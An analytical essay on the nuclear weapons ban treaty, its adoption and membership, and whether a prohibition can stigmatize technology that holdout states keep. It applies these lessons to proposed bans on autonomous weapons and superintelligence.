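# Lessons of the nuclear ban treaty for campaigns to prohibit AI that its leading developers refuse to give up

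## The nuclear ban treaty and the proposed prohibitions on AI

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, or ban treaty, commits its members to renounce nuclear weapons completely. In July 2017, 122 states voted at the United Nations to adopt it, and it came into force in January 2021. None of the nine countries that have nuclear weapons has joined. The treaty's promoters expected this but went ahead anyway, hoping that a prohibition would stigmatize the weapons and eventually put pressure on countries outside the treaty too. Newer campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons and a prohibition on superintelligence are in a comparable position, because some of the governments and companies furthest ahead with each technology refuse to agree.

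### What the treaty forbids

A state that joins the United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (TPNW, 2017) promises never, under any circumstances, to develop, test, make, acquire, possess, stockpile, transfer, receive, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to let another country station them on its soil. It also promises not to assist or encourage anyone else to do any of this. The ban on assistance and encouragement matters most to countries that have no nuclear weapons but rely on an ally's. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026), a survey of every country's position, interprets joining as a commitment never to rely on such protection.

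The article does not mention financing or transit, and what "assist" covers is open to argument. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), the coalition that campaigned for the treaty and won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize, takes it to include financing the manufacture of nuclear weapons and letting them pass through a country's waters or airspace. ICAN gave this reading in its press release on the day of adoption, which the Future of Life Institute adapted as *United Nations Adopts Ban on Nuclear Weapons* (2017). Cuba took the same view in a declaration included in the depositary's record, the United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*.

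A nuclear-armed state can join the treaty in two ways. It can dismantle its arsenal and then join, with an international authority verifying the result. Or it can join before disarming, take its weapons off operational status at once and destroy them on a binding timetable, which it negotiates with that authority and the other members approve. Destruction can take ten years at most, according to ICAN's booklet *A ban on nuclear weapons* (2026). The treaty leaves its members to designate the authority. *The Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Perkovich, 2017), a Carnegie Endowment paper published while negotiators were still working on a draft, listed the lack of rigorous verification and enforcement among the draft's main faults.

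Members must also help people under their jurisdiction harmed by the use or testing of nuclear weapons, take steps to clean up contaminated land, and encourage other states to join. They cannot attach reservations, which in many treaties let a state opt out of particular articles. They can withdraw on twelve months' notice if they decide that extraordinary events have put their supreme interests at risk.

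### From the humanitarian conferences to the 2017 vote

The ban treaty grew out of frustration with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which allows five states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member. In return, all members must pursue negotiations on disarmament in good faith. The five repeated that commitment in 1995, and a conference in 2010 agreed on 22 specific disarmament actions. Perkovich cites a 2015 count of clear progress on five of the 22 and limited progress on six more. By then every nuclear-armed state was modernizing its arsenal, and some were enlarging theirs.

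Campaign groups and a few governments, led by Austria, Mexico and Norway, responded by shifting the debate to what a nuclear explosion does to people and whether anyone could help them afterwards. Arguments about deterrence and strategic balance had favored the states that had the weapons. The new approach, now called humanitarian disarmament, seeks to ban a weapon because of the harm it does, and is usually led by small and middle-sized states and campaign groups. It already had a basis in the final document of the 2010 conference, which, as the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) notes, expressed deep concern about the humanitarian consequences of any nuclear use.

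Norway hosted the first conference on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons in Oslo in March 2013. Delegates from 128 governments heard evidence on what a detonation does in its first hours and days. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons*, both the delegates and the relief agencies were convinced that nobody could respond adequately to one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2014) reported that India and Pakistan attended, but none of the five permanent members of the Security Council did. Later that year, 125 states signed a joint statement on the subject at the UN General Assembly. Mexico held a second conference in Nayarit in February 2014 on the wider and longer-term effects. Among other findings, the movement relied on studies suggesting that a war with about a hundred nuclear weapons, a small share of the world's stock, could disturb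 the climate enough to cause famine for more than a billion people.

Austria closed the third conference, held in Vienna in December 2014, with a pledge to act on the evidence. It promised to "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons", according to *The humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons (HINW)* by IPPNW, an international federation of physicians against nuclear war. Treaties already banned biological and chemical weapons outright, but no global treaty banned nuclear ones. Other states endorsed the text, and by May 2015 it had become the Humanitarian Pledge.

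In December 2016 the General Assembly voted to open negotiations. Perkovich counts 113 states in favor and 48 voting no or abstaining, and says most of the 48 rely to some degree on nuclear deterrence. The talks took about four weeks, spread over March, June and July 2017. On July 7, 122 states voted for the finished text. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained (American Society of International Law [ASIL], 2017).

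The nuclear-armed states had stayed away, and on the day of the vote the United States, Britain and France jointly announced that they did not intend ever to join the treaty. The UK government's *UK statement on treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons* argued that the treaty would not bring a world without nuclear weapons any closer, that it might weaken the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that Britain needed to keep its deterrent in an unpredictable world. The statement also rejected any argument that the ban could develop into customary international law, which is unwritten and can bind states without their signature.

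### Who has joined and who has stayed out

The treaty needed fifty ratifications to take effect. Honduras supplied the fiftieth on October 24, 2020, and the treaty entered into force ninety days later, on January 22, 2021. By the end of November 2026 it had 75 full members and 26 other signatories, according to the UN report that allAfrica republished as *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). A signature declares an intention to join, and only ratification or accession commits a state to the whole treaty.

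Together the 101 states make up just over half of the 197 that the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor counts. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025) reported that the total passed the halfway mark in September 2025, when Kyrgyzstan signed. Support varies widely by region. The Monitor classes all 54 African states as members, signatories or other supporters. It classes 33 of Europe's 47 states as opposed, and the only full members there are Austria, Ireland, Malta, San Marino and the Holy See. Two members gave up nuclear weapons in the 1990s, long before the treaty existed. South Africa dismantled the bombs it had built, and Kazakhstan gave up more than 1,400 Soviet weapons left on its territory.

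Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) lists the nine nuclear-armed states that have not joined the treaty: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. These states are holdouts, a term used here for any state or company that has or is developing a technology and refuses to join a prohibition of it. There are also 33 "umbrella" states, which have no nuclear weapons but rely on an ally's for protection. They are Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and 29 European states.

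The treaty's members held their first review conference in New York from November 30 to December 4, 2026. In a joint declaration, they attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and called on every state outside the treaty to join, as Jiji Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026), put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

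### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva forum

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 organizations in over 70 countries, wants a binding treaty to keep such weapons under meaningful human control, which means that a person understands, decides on and answers for each use of force. The campaign's chronicle, *The story so far*, describes what supportive governments want. A 2023 declaration by Caribbean states, for instance, would prohibit unpredictable or uncontrollable weapons that use force without meaningful human control, prohibit those meant for use against people, and regulate the rest. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross committee asked states to finish negotiating a treaty by 2026.

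Most governments share the worry about autonomous weapons. In December 2023 the General Assembly passed a resolution on their dangers by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Russia and India voted against it. But the resolution created no prohibition, so governments gave up little by voting for it. The United States voted yes, and earlier that year it had put forward a non-binding political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which Stop Killer Robots called feeble. Industry has made only partial promises. Boston Dynamics and several other robot makers pledged in 2022 not to weaponize their general-purpose robots, while Boston Dynamics' owner, Hyundai, was developing weapons with autonomous capabilities through another subsidiary.

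Most of the formal talks have taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which members can add protocols on particular weapons, as they did in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind. The CCW works by consensus, so any participating state can block a proposal by formally objecting. In July 2022 ten states proposed a roadmap toward a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, but five days of talks ended in a report with no prohibitions or regulations. Stop Killer Robots blamed Russia, and has since pressed for negotiations in the General Assembly, where a majority can carry a decision. In November 2026 the Geneva forum agreed to start developing rules, though The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that it remains undecided whether they will be binding.

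Under a consensus rule, the Netherlands alone could have blocked the ban treaty. That veto power helps explain why Britain insisted in its 2017 statement that only "a consensus-based approach" can produce results on nuclear disarmament.

### Superintelligence

Superintelligence means AI that would far exceed human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Since September 2026, however, the US government has used "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind, including systems that the campaigns do not want to prohibit.

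The best-known demand comes from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that had organized an open letter from more than 3,700 scientists in support of the nuclear ban negotiations. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, signed it. PauseAI, a grassroots group, asks for an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general-purpose systems until developers know how to make them safe. Both demands are conditional, whereas members of the nuclear ban treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to develop or possess nuclear weapons.

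The companies concerned are openly pursuing superintelligence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Reflections* (2025) that the company was beginning to aim for it, and Meta set up a division called Superintelligence Labs the same year. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to impose centralized control on AI.

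### The question

These proposals differ in how much they would forbid. A comprehensive ban prohibits developing, having and using a whole class of technology. The ban treaty is one, and a prohibition on superintelligence would be another for as long as it lasted. A narrow use norm limits one use of a technology but not its development or other uses. (A norm is a shared standard of what a certain kind of actor ought to do, whether or not it is law.) In 2024, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed one such norm, that humans and not AI should control the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The treaty that Stop Killer Robots wants falls between a comprehensive ban and a narrow use norm, since it would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others.

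In a release of July 2017, ICAN argued that a prohibition can change the conduct of those who reject it, and that new norms alter policy "even in states not party to the treaty". A day later, the British government said it expected no such effect. There are now nine years of evidence on nuclear weapons, and longer records for landmines and cluster munitions, which other treaties ban despite the refusal of major military powers to join. This evidence concerns weapons that already existed and that governments controlled. It does not settle whether a prohibition would work the same way for autonomous weapons, or for a kind of AI that private companies are trying to build, and the answer may differ between the two.

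## How a treaty is supposed to stigmatize what its opponents keep

Stigma is a mark of disgrace attached to a thing or practice, and those who keep the thing suffer socially or politically. The idea comes from sociology, where Erving Goffman in 1963 described a stigma as an attribute that deeply discredits someone because it clashes with what others expect of that kind of person. Adler-Nissen (2014), in *Stigma Management in International Relations*, applied the idea to states that break international norms.

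Stigma requires more than criticism. Adler-Nissen uses a four-part definition by the sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan, in which people label a difference, connect the label to a stereotype, separate "them" from "us", and then take away the outsiders' status or discriminate against them. The Corruption Perceptions Index, for example, labels countries by how corrupt they seem, and aid donors take some notice of it. For Adler-Nissen, such a label falls short of full stigma unless loss of status and discrimination come with it.

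Campaigners usually talk about stigmatizing nuclear weapons, not the countries that own them. A senior representative of a nuclear-armed state expressed the same preference at a closed seminar in Brussels. Sauer and Reveraert (2018), in *The potential stigmatizing effect of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, disagree. They think the stigma has to reach governments because its purpose is to change what governments do.

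### Stigma compared with law, taboo, unpopularity and deterrence

Several other things can restrain a government, and it is easy to credit stigma with their effects.

Austria in 2000 is a fairly pure case of stigma. When Jörg Haider's far-right Freedom Party entered the government, the other fourteen members of the European Union froze bilateral relations with Austria. Austria had broken no law, and the European Commission said it would cut working relations only if Austria breached the EU treaties. The party was popular with Austrian voters, similar parties existed elsewhere in Europe, and nobody was threatening force. Even so, French President Jacques Chirac did not want to be photographed with the Austrian chancellor.

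An act can be illegal or unpopular without being stigmatized. Driving slightly over the speed limit is against the law almost everywhere, but few people think less of a neighbor who does it. Similarly, a country does not become an outcast by levying a tax, even though most people dislike paying it.

A taboo is a prohibition so strong that people hardly consider the act an option. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued that a taboo developed against using nuclear weapons, especially using them first, even during the Cold War. The taboo did not cover owning them. In a passage that Sauer and Reveraert quote, Tannenwald wrote that American leaders came to believe the weapons "should not really be used" but would not give up deterrence. At the time, possession brought prestige, and no global treaty banned use or possession. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States did not use nuclear weapons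 against Iraq, which had none to retaliate with, although it had little military need to use them.

Deterrence works through fear of retaliation. The governments of Pakistan and India are not ashamed of their nuclear weapons. Pakistan keeps them to deter India, and India cites threats from Pakistan and China.

The ban treaty tries to extend disapproval of using nuclear weapons to possessing them. Considine reports that some critics worry a norm against possession could undermine the older norm against use. A government may leave its weapons unused because of the taboo on use or because it fears retaliation. Either way, its restraint is little evidence of whether the treaty has made owning them disgraceful.

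### Four premises

The British disarmament group Article 36 says on its web page *Nuclear Weapons* that it worked out the argument for a ban without the nuclear-armed states. Its briefing paper *Banning nuclear weapons without the nuclear armed states* (2013) lists the ways in which such a treaty would have an effect: legal clarity, stigma, limits on investment, complications for military cooperation, and a stronger community of states opposed to the weapons. Put in causal order, the theory has four premises:

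1. The treaty relabels nuclear weapons, so that people see an outlawed weapon of mass destruction where they used to see a source of security and prestige.
2. The label spreads through law, finance, the media and allied governments until it reaches people whose opinion or cooperation the holdouts need.
3. The holdouts care about the resulting cost.
4. That cost comes to outweigh what they gain from keeping the weapons.

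All four have to hold before a treaty can lead a holdout to disarm.

Beatrice Fihn, then ICAN's executive director, wanted to put nuclear weapons "alongside chemical and biological weapons, as relics we have evolved beyond" (Conn 2017, *Support Grows for UN Nuclear Weapons Ban*). The states behind the treaty had already named stigmatizing the weapons as an aim in their Humanitarian Pledge. Hellmut Lagos, a diplomat from Chile, which has since joined the treaty, said in 2016 that even without the nuclear-armed states a treaty would matter for "stigmatizing and delegitimizing nuclear weapons in the eyes of the citizens" of those states and their allies.

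The treaty's wording serves this purpose. Article 1 (reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026) gives "each State Party" the same list of prohibitions, with no separate class of permitted owners. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does have such a class, and Tony Blair relied on it in 2007 when he told Parliament that the treaty made Britain's right to possess nuclear weapons "absolutely clear". *A Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapons* (2014), by the group Article 36, argued that a ban would take away this defense. The nuclear-armed states would be exempt only because they had refused to join, not because they had any special status.

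Observers disagree about how far the new label has replaced the old one. The political scientist Charli Carpenter wrote that the humanitarian argument had demoted nuclear weapons to "a stigmatized means of warfare", according to UMass Amherst's *Charli Carpenter Writes About the Movement Against Nuclear Weapons* (2024). But nuclear weapons are harder to stigmatize than the weapons targeted by earlier campaigns, which, as Considine notes, had seemed relatively unproblematic before the campaigns turned opinion against them. Nuclear weapons had admirers such as Boris Johnson, who warned in 2015, when he was mayor of London, that Britain would become "a kind of military capon" (a castrated rooster) without its nuclear submarines.

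Law is the most direct way for the treaty to spread stigma. Members promise not to assist with nuclear weapons, so the campaign group Article 36 expected them to close their ports and territory to other countries' warheads and to make it a crime for individuals to help. It also cited a 2013 count of 298 institutions that had invested about $314 billion in 27 companies involved in producing nuclear weapons. Many of these institutions were in countries without nuclear weapons, where a ban could apply. But each member decides for itself whether the treaty covers financing, as ICAN UK (2017) acknowledged.

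The media and parliaments are supposed to spread the stigma within the nuclear-armed states. Sauer and Reveraert think the humanitarian argument helps here because ordinary people can follow it more easily than the technical language of deterrence. Article 36 gave the example of Britain's debate over replacing its Trident submarines. Even if ministers dismissed the treaty as irrelevant, their critics could ask why Britain was spending so much on something that much of the world had outlawed.

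Allied governments matter because some help run the nuclear system. Five NATO members (Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey) host American nuclear weapons under bilateral agreements. Article 36 argued that they could join the treaty and stay in NATO, though they might have to revisit those agreements. Any ally that joined might also have to renounce the promise of nuclear protection. Brad Roberts, a former US defense official who opposed the treaty, warned that this would do "significant damage to the US nuclear umbrella".

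These channels put two kinds of pressure on a government. It may feel ashamed, or fear that its voters do, and it may lose investors, ports and bases. The second kind makes the theory more robust because it can work even on a government that does not care what others think, but it depends on banks and allies being willing to act.

Fihn argued that stigma creates perceptions that may be "incompatible with the identity a state wishes to hold in the world". This assumes that the state wants an identity that nuclear weapons would damage. Article 36 conceded that some governments "might pay little heed" to norms when they believe vital interests are at stake, but thought a treaty could change how they understood those interests.

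Sauer and Reveraert raise a more basic difficulty. Goffman thought that stigma takes hold only if its bearer shares the beliefs of those who impose it. As long as nuclear-armed states regard the weapons as prestigious, disapproval from others does not stigmatize them. Advocates reply that the nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty already share the relevant beliefs, because they joined in the 2010 statement of deep concern about the humanitarian consequences of nuclear use. That reply is weak, because a government can sincerely believe both that nuclear war would be a catastrophe and that its own arsenal prevents one.

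Another problem is that stigma, in Link and Phelan's account, depends on power, and their examples are of strong groups stigmatizing weak ones. Under the ban treaty, mostly weaker states are supposed to stigmatize the strongest. Sauer and Reveraert answer with Hannah Arendt's idea that power is the ability of a group to act together, which the non-nuclear majority gained when it organized. This explains well how the majority got its treaty, but less well how it could make the United States or China lose status, let alone suffer discrimination.

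Campaigners have said least about the premise that stigma can outweigh the benefits of keeping nuclear weapons. Article 36 expected a ban to make it politically harder to keep the weapons and to reduce the incentive to get them, but did not estimate by how much. Governments think the weapons provide security and prestige, and military, scientific and industrial organizations support keeping them to protect their own budgets.

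South Africa is the favorite example of a country that decided it was better off without nuclear weapons. According to Archbishop Desmond Tutu, President F.W. de Klerk called giving up the bomb "an essential part of our transition from a pariah state". But South Africa was a pariah because of apartheid, and it disarmed as part of a much larger change. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory after the Cold War, under Western pressure, because their leaders calculated that the disadvantages of keeping them outweighed the benefits. Outside pressure can clearly matter, but none of these four countries was a great power with a long-established arsenal.

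The physicist Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, gave Conn a less demanding version of the theory, in which stigma would first push countries to cut their arsenals "down to the minimal size needed for deterrence". The stigma would then have to outweigh only the value of the surplus weapons. Conn writes that the Pentagon had suggested about 300 weapons could ensure deterrence, when the United States had around 7,000. Cuts like that would be a large achievement, but they would leave in place the deterrence that the treaty's members want to end.

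### How norms spread

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the best-known account of how a minority's moral view becomes an international standard. It divides the life of a norm into three stages.

In the first stage, emergence, people with strong views about what is right try to persuade governments. Finnemore and Sikkink call them norm entrepreneurs. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, became one after witnessing the battle of Solferino in 1859, and helped found what is now the International Committee of the Red Cross. Norm entrepreneurs need an organization to work through and a new way of describing the issue. In the campaign for the ban treaty, ICAN was the organization, and the humanitarian conferences provided the new description.

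If enough states adopt the norm, a cascade follows. Governments join quickly, even where nobody at home is demanding it, because other governments praise those that conform and censure those that don't, sometimes with sanctions. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that governments give in because they want to look legitimate, including to their own citizens, because they want to belong, and because their leaders want to think well of themselves. Many norms never reach the last stage, internalization, when people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. Hardly anyone now debates whether women should vote, for example.

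A cascade starts at a tipping point, which in the cases Finnemore and Sikkink reviewed rarely came before about a third of all states had adopted the norm. Twenty states gave women the vote between 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Support for a landmine ban grew faster. About 60 states supported a ban by May 1997, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's count 124 had signed up by December.

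By this measure, the ban treaty passed the threshold some time ago. Its full members alone make up 38 percent of the world's states. Finnemore and Sikkink also suggest treating a treaty's entry into force as a rough sign of critical mass, which would put the tipping point in January 2021.

But they add that it matters which states join. A "critical state" is one without which the norm cannot achieve its practical goal. France and Britain were critical to banning landmines because both produced them, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. The French and British decisions in mid-1997 to support the treaty may have helped set off the cascade. Not every critical state has to agree, since the landmine norm spread even though the United States stayed out. States can also be critical because of their moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela.

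South Africa has joined the ban treaty, but none of the nuclear-armed or umbrella states have. Most members had nothing to give up, so their number is a poor guide to how close the treaty is to its goal. Finnemore and Sikkink offer the one-third figure as a tentative hypothesis and note that no one has developed a theoretical explanation for why norms tip when they do.

Norms seem to spread more easily when they are clear and specific, and when they prohibit bodily harm to innocent people, especially if the chain from cause to harm is short. Finnemore and Sikkink use this to explain why campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while a temperance campaign, which many of the same people organized, did not. A ban on nuclear weapons has these qualities. Richard Price, who studied the prohibition of chemical weapons, doubted that such qualities determine whether a norm succeeds.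 He argued that chemical weapons are no more terrible than others that remain legal, and that their association with poison, which states had already prohibited, helped sustain the ban. If Price is right, campaigners cannot rely on the horror of a weapon and have to connect it with something people already reject.

### How states respond to stigma

Finnemore and Sikkink's account is mostly about states that give in. Adler-Nissen uses Goffman's work on how people cope with stigma to describe three ways states respond to it.

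A stigmatized state can accept the label. West Germany did so after 1945, when it sought the approval of the countries that had condemned it. It joined the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951 and NATO in 1955, and much later presented itself as having a special responsibility to promote human rights. The process was slow, and the Nazi past became a serious political issue there only in the 1980s. A nuclear holdout that responded similarly would admit that its arsenal was wrong, dismantle it and perhaps advocate for the treaty. But Germany had strong reasons to seek acceptance because it had lost a war and was under occupation when the process began, and no nuclear-armed state is in a comparable position.

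A state can also reject the label by accepting the standard but denying that it has fallen short. Austria's leaders insisted in 2000 that they shared Europe's democratic values and that a free election had produced their government. The sanctions embarrassed the fourteen governments that had imposed them. They lifted the sanctions after seven months, on the advice of a committee that found they had offended Austrian voters and strengthened the Freedom Party. A holdout following Austria's example would say that it too wants a world without nuclear weapons, describe its own arsenal as lawful and responsible, and wait for its critics to give up. Its public might well rally behind it. Sauer and Reveraert classify the joint American, British and French statement of July 2017 as this kind of response.

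The United States tried for decades to isolate Cuba as a communist tyranny, but Cuba's leaders treated the accusation as a badge of honor. They claimed to represent a better model of society and looked for allies who agreed. Adler-Nissen calls this counter-stigmatization, and thinks it can turn the stigma back on the accuser. A nuclear holdout that responded this way would boast of its weapons as the guarantee of national survival or world peace, seek the company of other holdouts and portray the treaty's supporters as reckless, and disarmament would become less likely.

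Sauer and Reveraert add two quieter responses. One is avoidance. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, European governments that host American bombs refuse to discuss them, and nuclear-armed states stayed away from the treaty negotiations. The other is evasion, in which a government admits to having the weapons but blames somebody else, as North Korea does when it points to the hostility of the United States. A holdout that avoids the subject may become more secretive without disarming, and one that blames a rival will keep its weapons as long as the rival seems dangerous.

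Adler-Nissen argues that a state's choice of response depends on how far it shares the norm and on its resources. Weak states may have little choice, but very powerful ones may feel able to ignore shaming, and she expects them to reject the stigma or turn it around. This is a problem for the theory behind the ban treaty, because the countries it most needs to move include the world's strongest. But domestic debate can change a government's response over time, and Sauer and Reveraert expect such debate to be livelier in democracies.

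### What would count as evidence

With this many possible responses, almost anything a holdout does can look like a reaction to stigma, whether it protests to reject the label or stays silent to avoid it. In 2014, Article 36 even argued that nuclear-armed states would oppose a ban precisely because they recognized its stigmatizing effect. Opposition does suggest that they expect the treaty to matter. But Roberts worried that the United States would lose allies' cooperation in deterrence, which is a practical concern and not a sign of shame. If compliance and defiance both count as evidence for the theory, nothing can disprove it, so the tests have to be more specific.

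Finnemore and Sikkink suggest looking for evidence of a norm in how governments justify themselves. The United States felt it had to explain why it still needed landmines in Korea, which would have been unnecessary without a norm against them. They treat this as separate from whether behavior changes. A government that makes excuses recognizes the norm, but it may go on making them for decades without changing what it does.

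| Premise | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty relabels the weapons | Officials in holdout states stop describing the weapons as a right or a source of prestige and start apologizing for them | Officials speak of them with more pride, or more countries want them |
| The label spreads | Banks, parliaments and allied governments change policy and give the treaty as a reason | Change stays within countries that never relied on nuclear weapons |
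| Holdouts care | They make concessions to reduce criticism, or lose votes, investors or cooperation over the issue | They ignore the treaty and lose nothing |
| The cost outweighs the gain | They retire weapons or cancel new ones when neither a safer world nor a tighter budget explains it | They keep or enlarge their arsenals even as criticism grows |

Banks and allied governments should also move sooner than the nuclear-armed states, because they have less at stake. Article 36 did not expect a ban to transform the policies of nuclear-armed states immediately, and women's suffrage took more than eighty years to reach its tipping point, so nine years without disarmament cannot refute the theory. But if banks and allied governments do not move sooner, more time is unlikely to help. A holdout may also move in stages, as Article 36 described, from denouncing a norm to quietly acting in line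 with it. This would support the theory even if the state never joined the treaty.

In 2018 Sauer and Reveraert predicted that Britain would be the nuclear-armed state most likely to come under pressure to disarm in the medium term. Britain had an active peace movement and a strained defense budget, the Scottish National Party opposed nuclear weapons, and Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the opposition, had said he would never use them. If stigma could not restrain Britain, there would be little reason to expect it to restrain Russia or China.

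## What the nuclear ban treaty has and has not changed

No nuclear-armed state has disarmed since 2017, and Russia and China are expanding their arsenals. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* reports that the treaty's supporters expressed alarm at the conference about the growing reliance on nuclear deterrence and the modernization of arsenals. But the treaty might still have had smaller effects, or kept the situation from getting even worse.

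### The record since 2017

Heather Williams's *On Theories of Change* (2026) cites an estimate that China's arsenal has been growing by about 20 percent a year and will reach 1,000 warheads by 2030. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. The United States may expand its forces too. In 2024 Vipin Narang, then a senior Pentagon official, said it might have to change the size or posture of its deployed forces unless China, Russia and North Korea changed course.

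Nuclear threats have become more open. Days after invading Ukraine in February 2022, Vladimir Putin announced a special alert for Russia's strategic forces, and Russia later widened the range of situations in which it might use nuclear weapons. Williams cites studies suggesting that Russia's threats may have slowed Western support for Ukraine early in the war. If the treaty had made such threats disgraceful, they should have harmed Russia. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said in 2025 that talk of using smaller nuclear weapons had once been "quite taboo", but that people now discussed their use as containable or permissible.

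Some allied governments have engaged with the treaty, but none has joined. The Netherlands took part in the 2017 negotiations because its parliament insisted, after a petition with 40,000 signatures. The Dutch government then voted against the text, which it considered incompatible with its NATO obligations. Germany, the Netherlands and Norway observed the members' first meeting in 2022, where the German delegate said Germany could not join because the treaty would conflict with its NATO membership. Finland and Sweden also observed, and have since joined NATO.

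Some people in East Asia want to rely more on nuclear weapons. Akira Kawasaki (2026), in *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* ("From banning nuclear weapons to abolishing them"), describes a debate in Japan about relaxing its long-standing non-nuclear principles so that the United States could bring nuclear weapons into the country. In a 2024 poll, 71 percent of South Koreans wanted their country to develop its own nuclear weapons, but in a separate survey only 34 percent of foreign policy and security elites supported this.

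The evidence on investors is mixed and rather old. The largest Dutch pension fund, ABP, dropped nuclear weapons from its portfolio along with tobacco. But in 2013 campaigners reported $314 billion of investment in nuclear weapons, and ICAN counted $748 billion between 2017 and 2019. The two counts may not cover the same companies or kinds of finance, so they do not prove that investment grew. Both also predate the treaty's entry into force, so they are a poor test of its effect.

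The members adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus at the Review Conference, according to Arete News. Another 46 countries attended as observers, but all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). In the declaration, the members warned of "rhetoric that could normalize the proliferation of nuclear weapons", which suggests that they see the weapons becoming more acceptable in some places.

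ICAN's Melissa Parke nevertheless argued that the conference had influenced two of the absent states. Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before, and France expanded its law on compensating test victims during the conference. Parke said both governments knew that this was a key issue for the conference. The timing suggests a link, but the evidence would be stronger if British or French ministers had cited the treaty as a reason. A government can also compensate the victims of old tests and remain just as committed to keeping its weapons.

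### The step-by-step approach

Williams describes the dispute over the treaty as one between two theories of change, or accounts of how a group expects its actions to achieve its goal. The nuclear-armed states and their allies favor what they call a step-by-step approach, in which relations between the major powers improve first. Military planners then conclude that they need fewer weapons, and governments negotiate, carry out and verify reductions. The states that own the weapons are the main actors, and they disarm after security improves.

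This theory has substantial historical support. The world has eliminated nearly 90 percent of its nuclear weapons since the Cold War peak, and the big reductions came when Washington and Moscow were on better terms. Frank Miller, a former Pentagon official, has said that new threat assessments by the Defense Department made the large cuts of the early 1990s possible, not the other way around.

But Williams sees several flaws in it. It explains how to shrink a large arsenal but not how to give up the last few weapons, which governments might keep forever. It treats nuclear weapons mainly as deterrents, although a military may also want them for tasks such as destroying deeply buried targets. It portrays governments as waiting for the world to become safer, when they help determine how safe it is. A single great power can also halt the process by invading a neighbor.

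Müller and Wunderlich (2020), in *Nuclear Disarmament without the Nuclear-Weapon States*, are harsher, because they think the nuclear-armed states themselves broke the step-by-step disarmament process. Non-Proliferation Treaty conferences in 1995 and 2000 agreed on disarmament agendas. In 2005 the Bush administration, supported by Russia and France, refused to honor past agreements because another government had made them in other circumstances. A step-by-step process cannot work if each new government can undo the previous steps.

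Williams herself calls the security environment of the early 2000s relatively stable, so a dangerous world is a weak excuse for what happened in 2005. George W. Bush was willing to reduce the American arsenal, and had said so in 2001, but his administration resisted being held to promises about reductions.

The step-by-step approach has not produced much since 2017 either. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's members failed to agree on a final document at their 2022 conference, as they had in 2015, and disputes derailed the 2026 conference as well, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). In 2019 the first Trump administration started talks on how to create better conditions for disarmament. Forty-two countries came to the first session, but the talks struggled once the pandemic forced them online.

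### The case for and against delegitimization

Williams calls the ban treaty's theory "delegitimization", and thinks it rests on three doubtful assumptions.

The first is that law drives nuclear disarmament. Legal agreements have helped to reduce arsenals, and Williams counts verifiable ones among past successes. But the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated those agreements over their own weapons and could check each other's compliance, while the states that negotiated the ban treaty had no nuclear weapons to reduce.

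The second assumption is that states without nuclear weapons can give nuclear-armed states a reason to change. Williams expects any change to depend on outside events, such as an improvement in security, and to require compromises from the treaty's members. The third assumption is that if some nuclear-armed states joined the treaty, the rest would follow. She fears that democracies might disarm while authoritarian governments kept their weapons.

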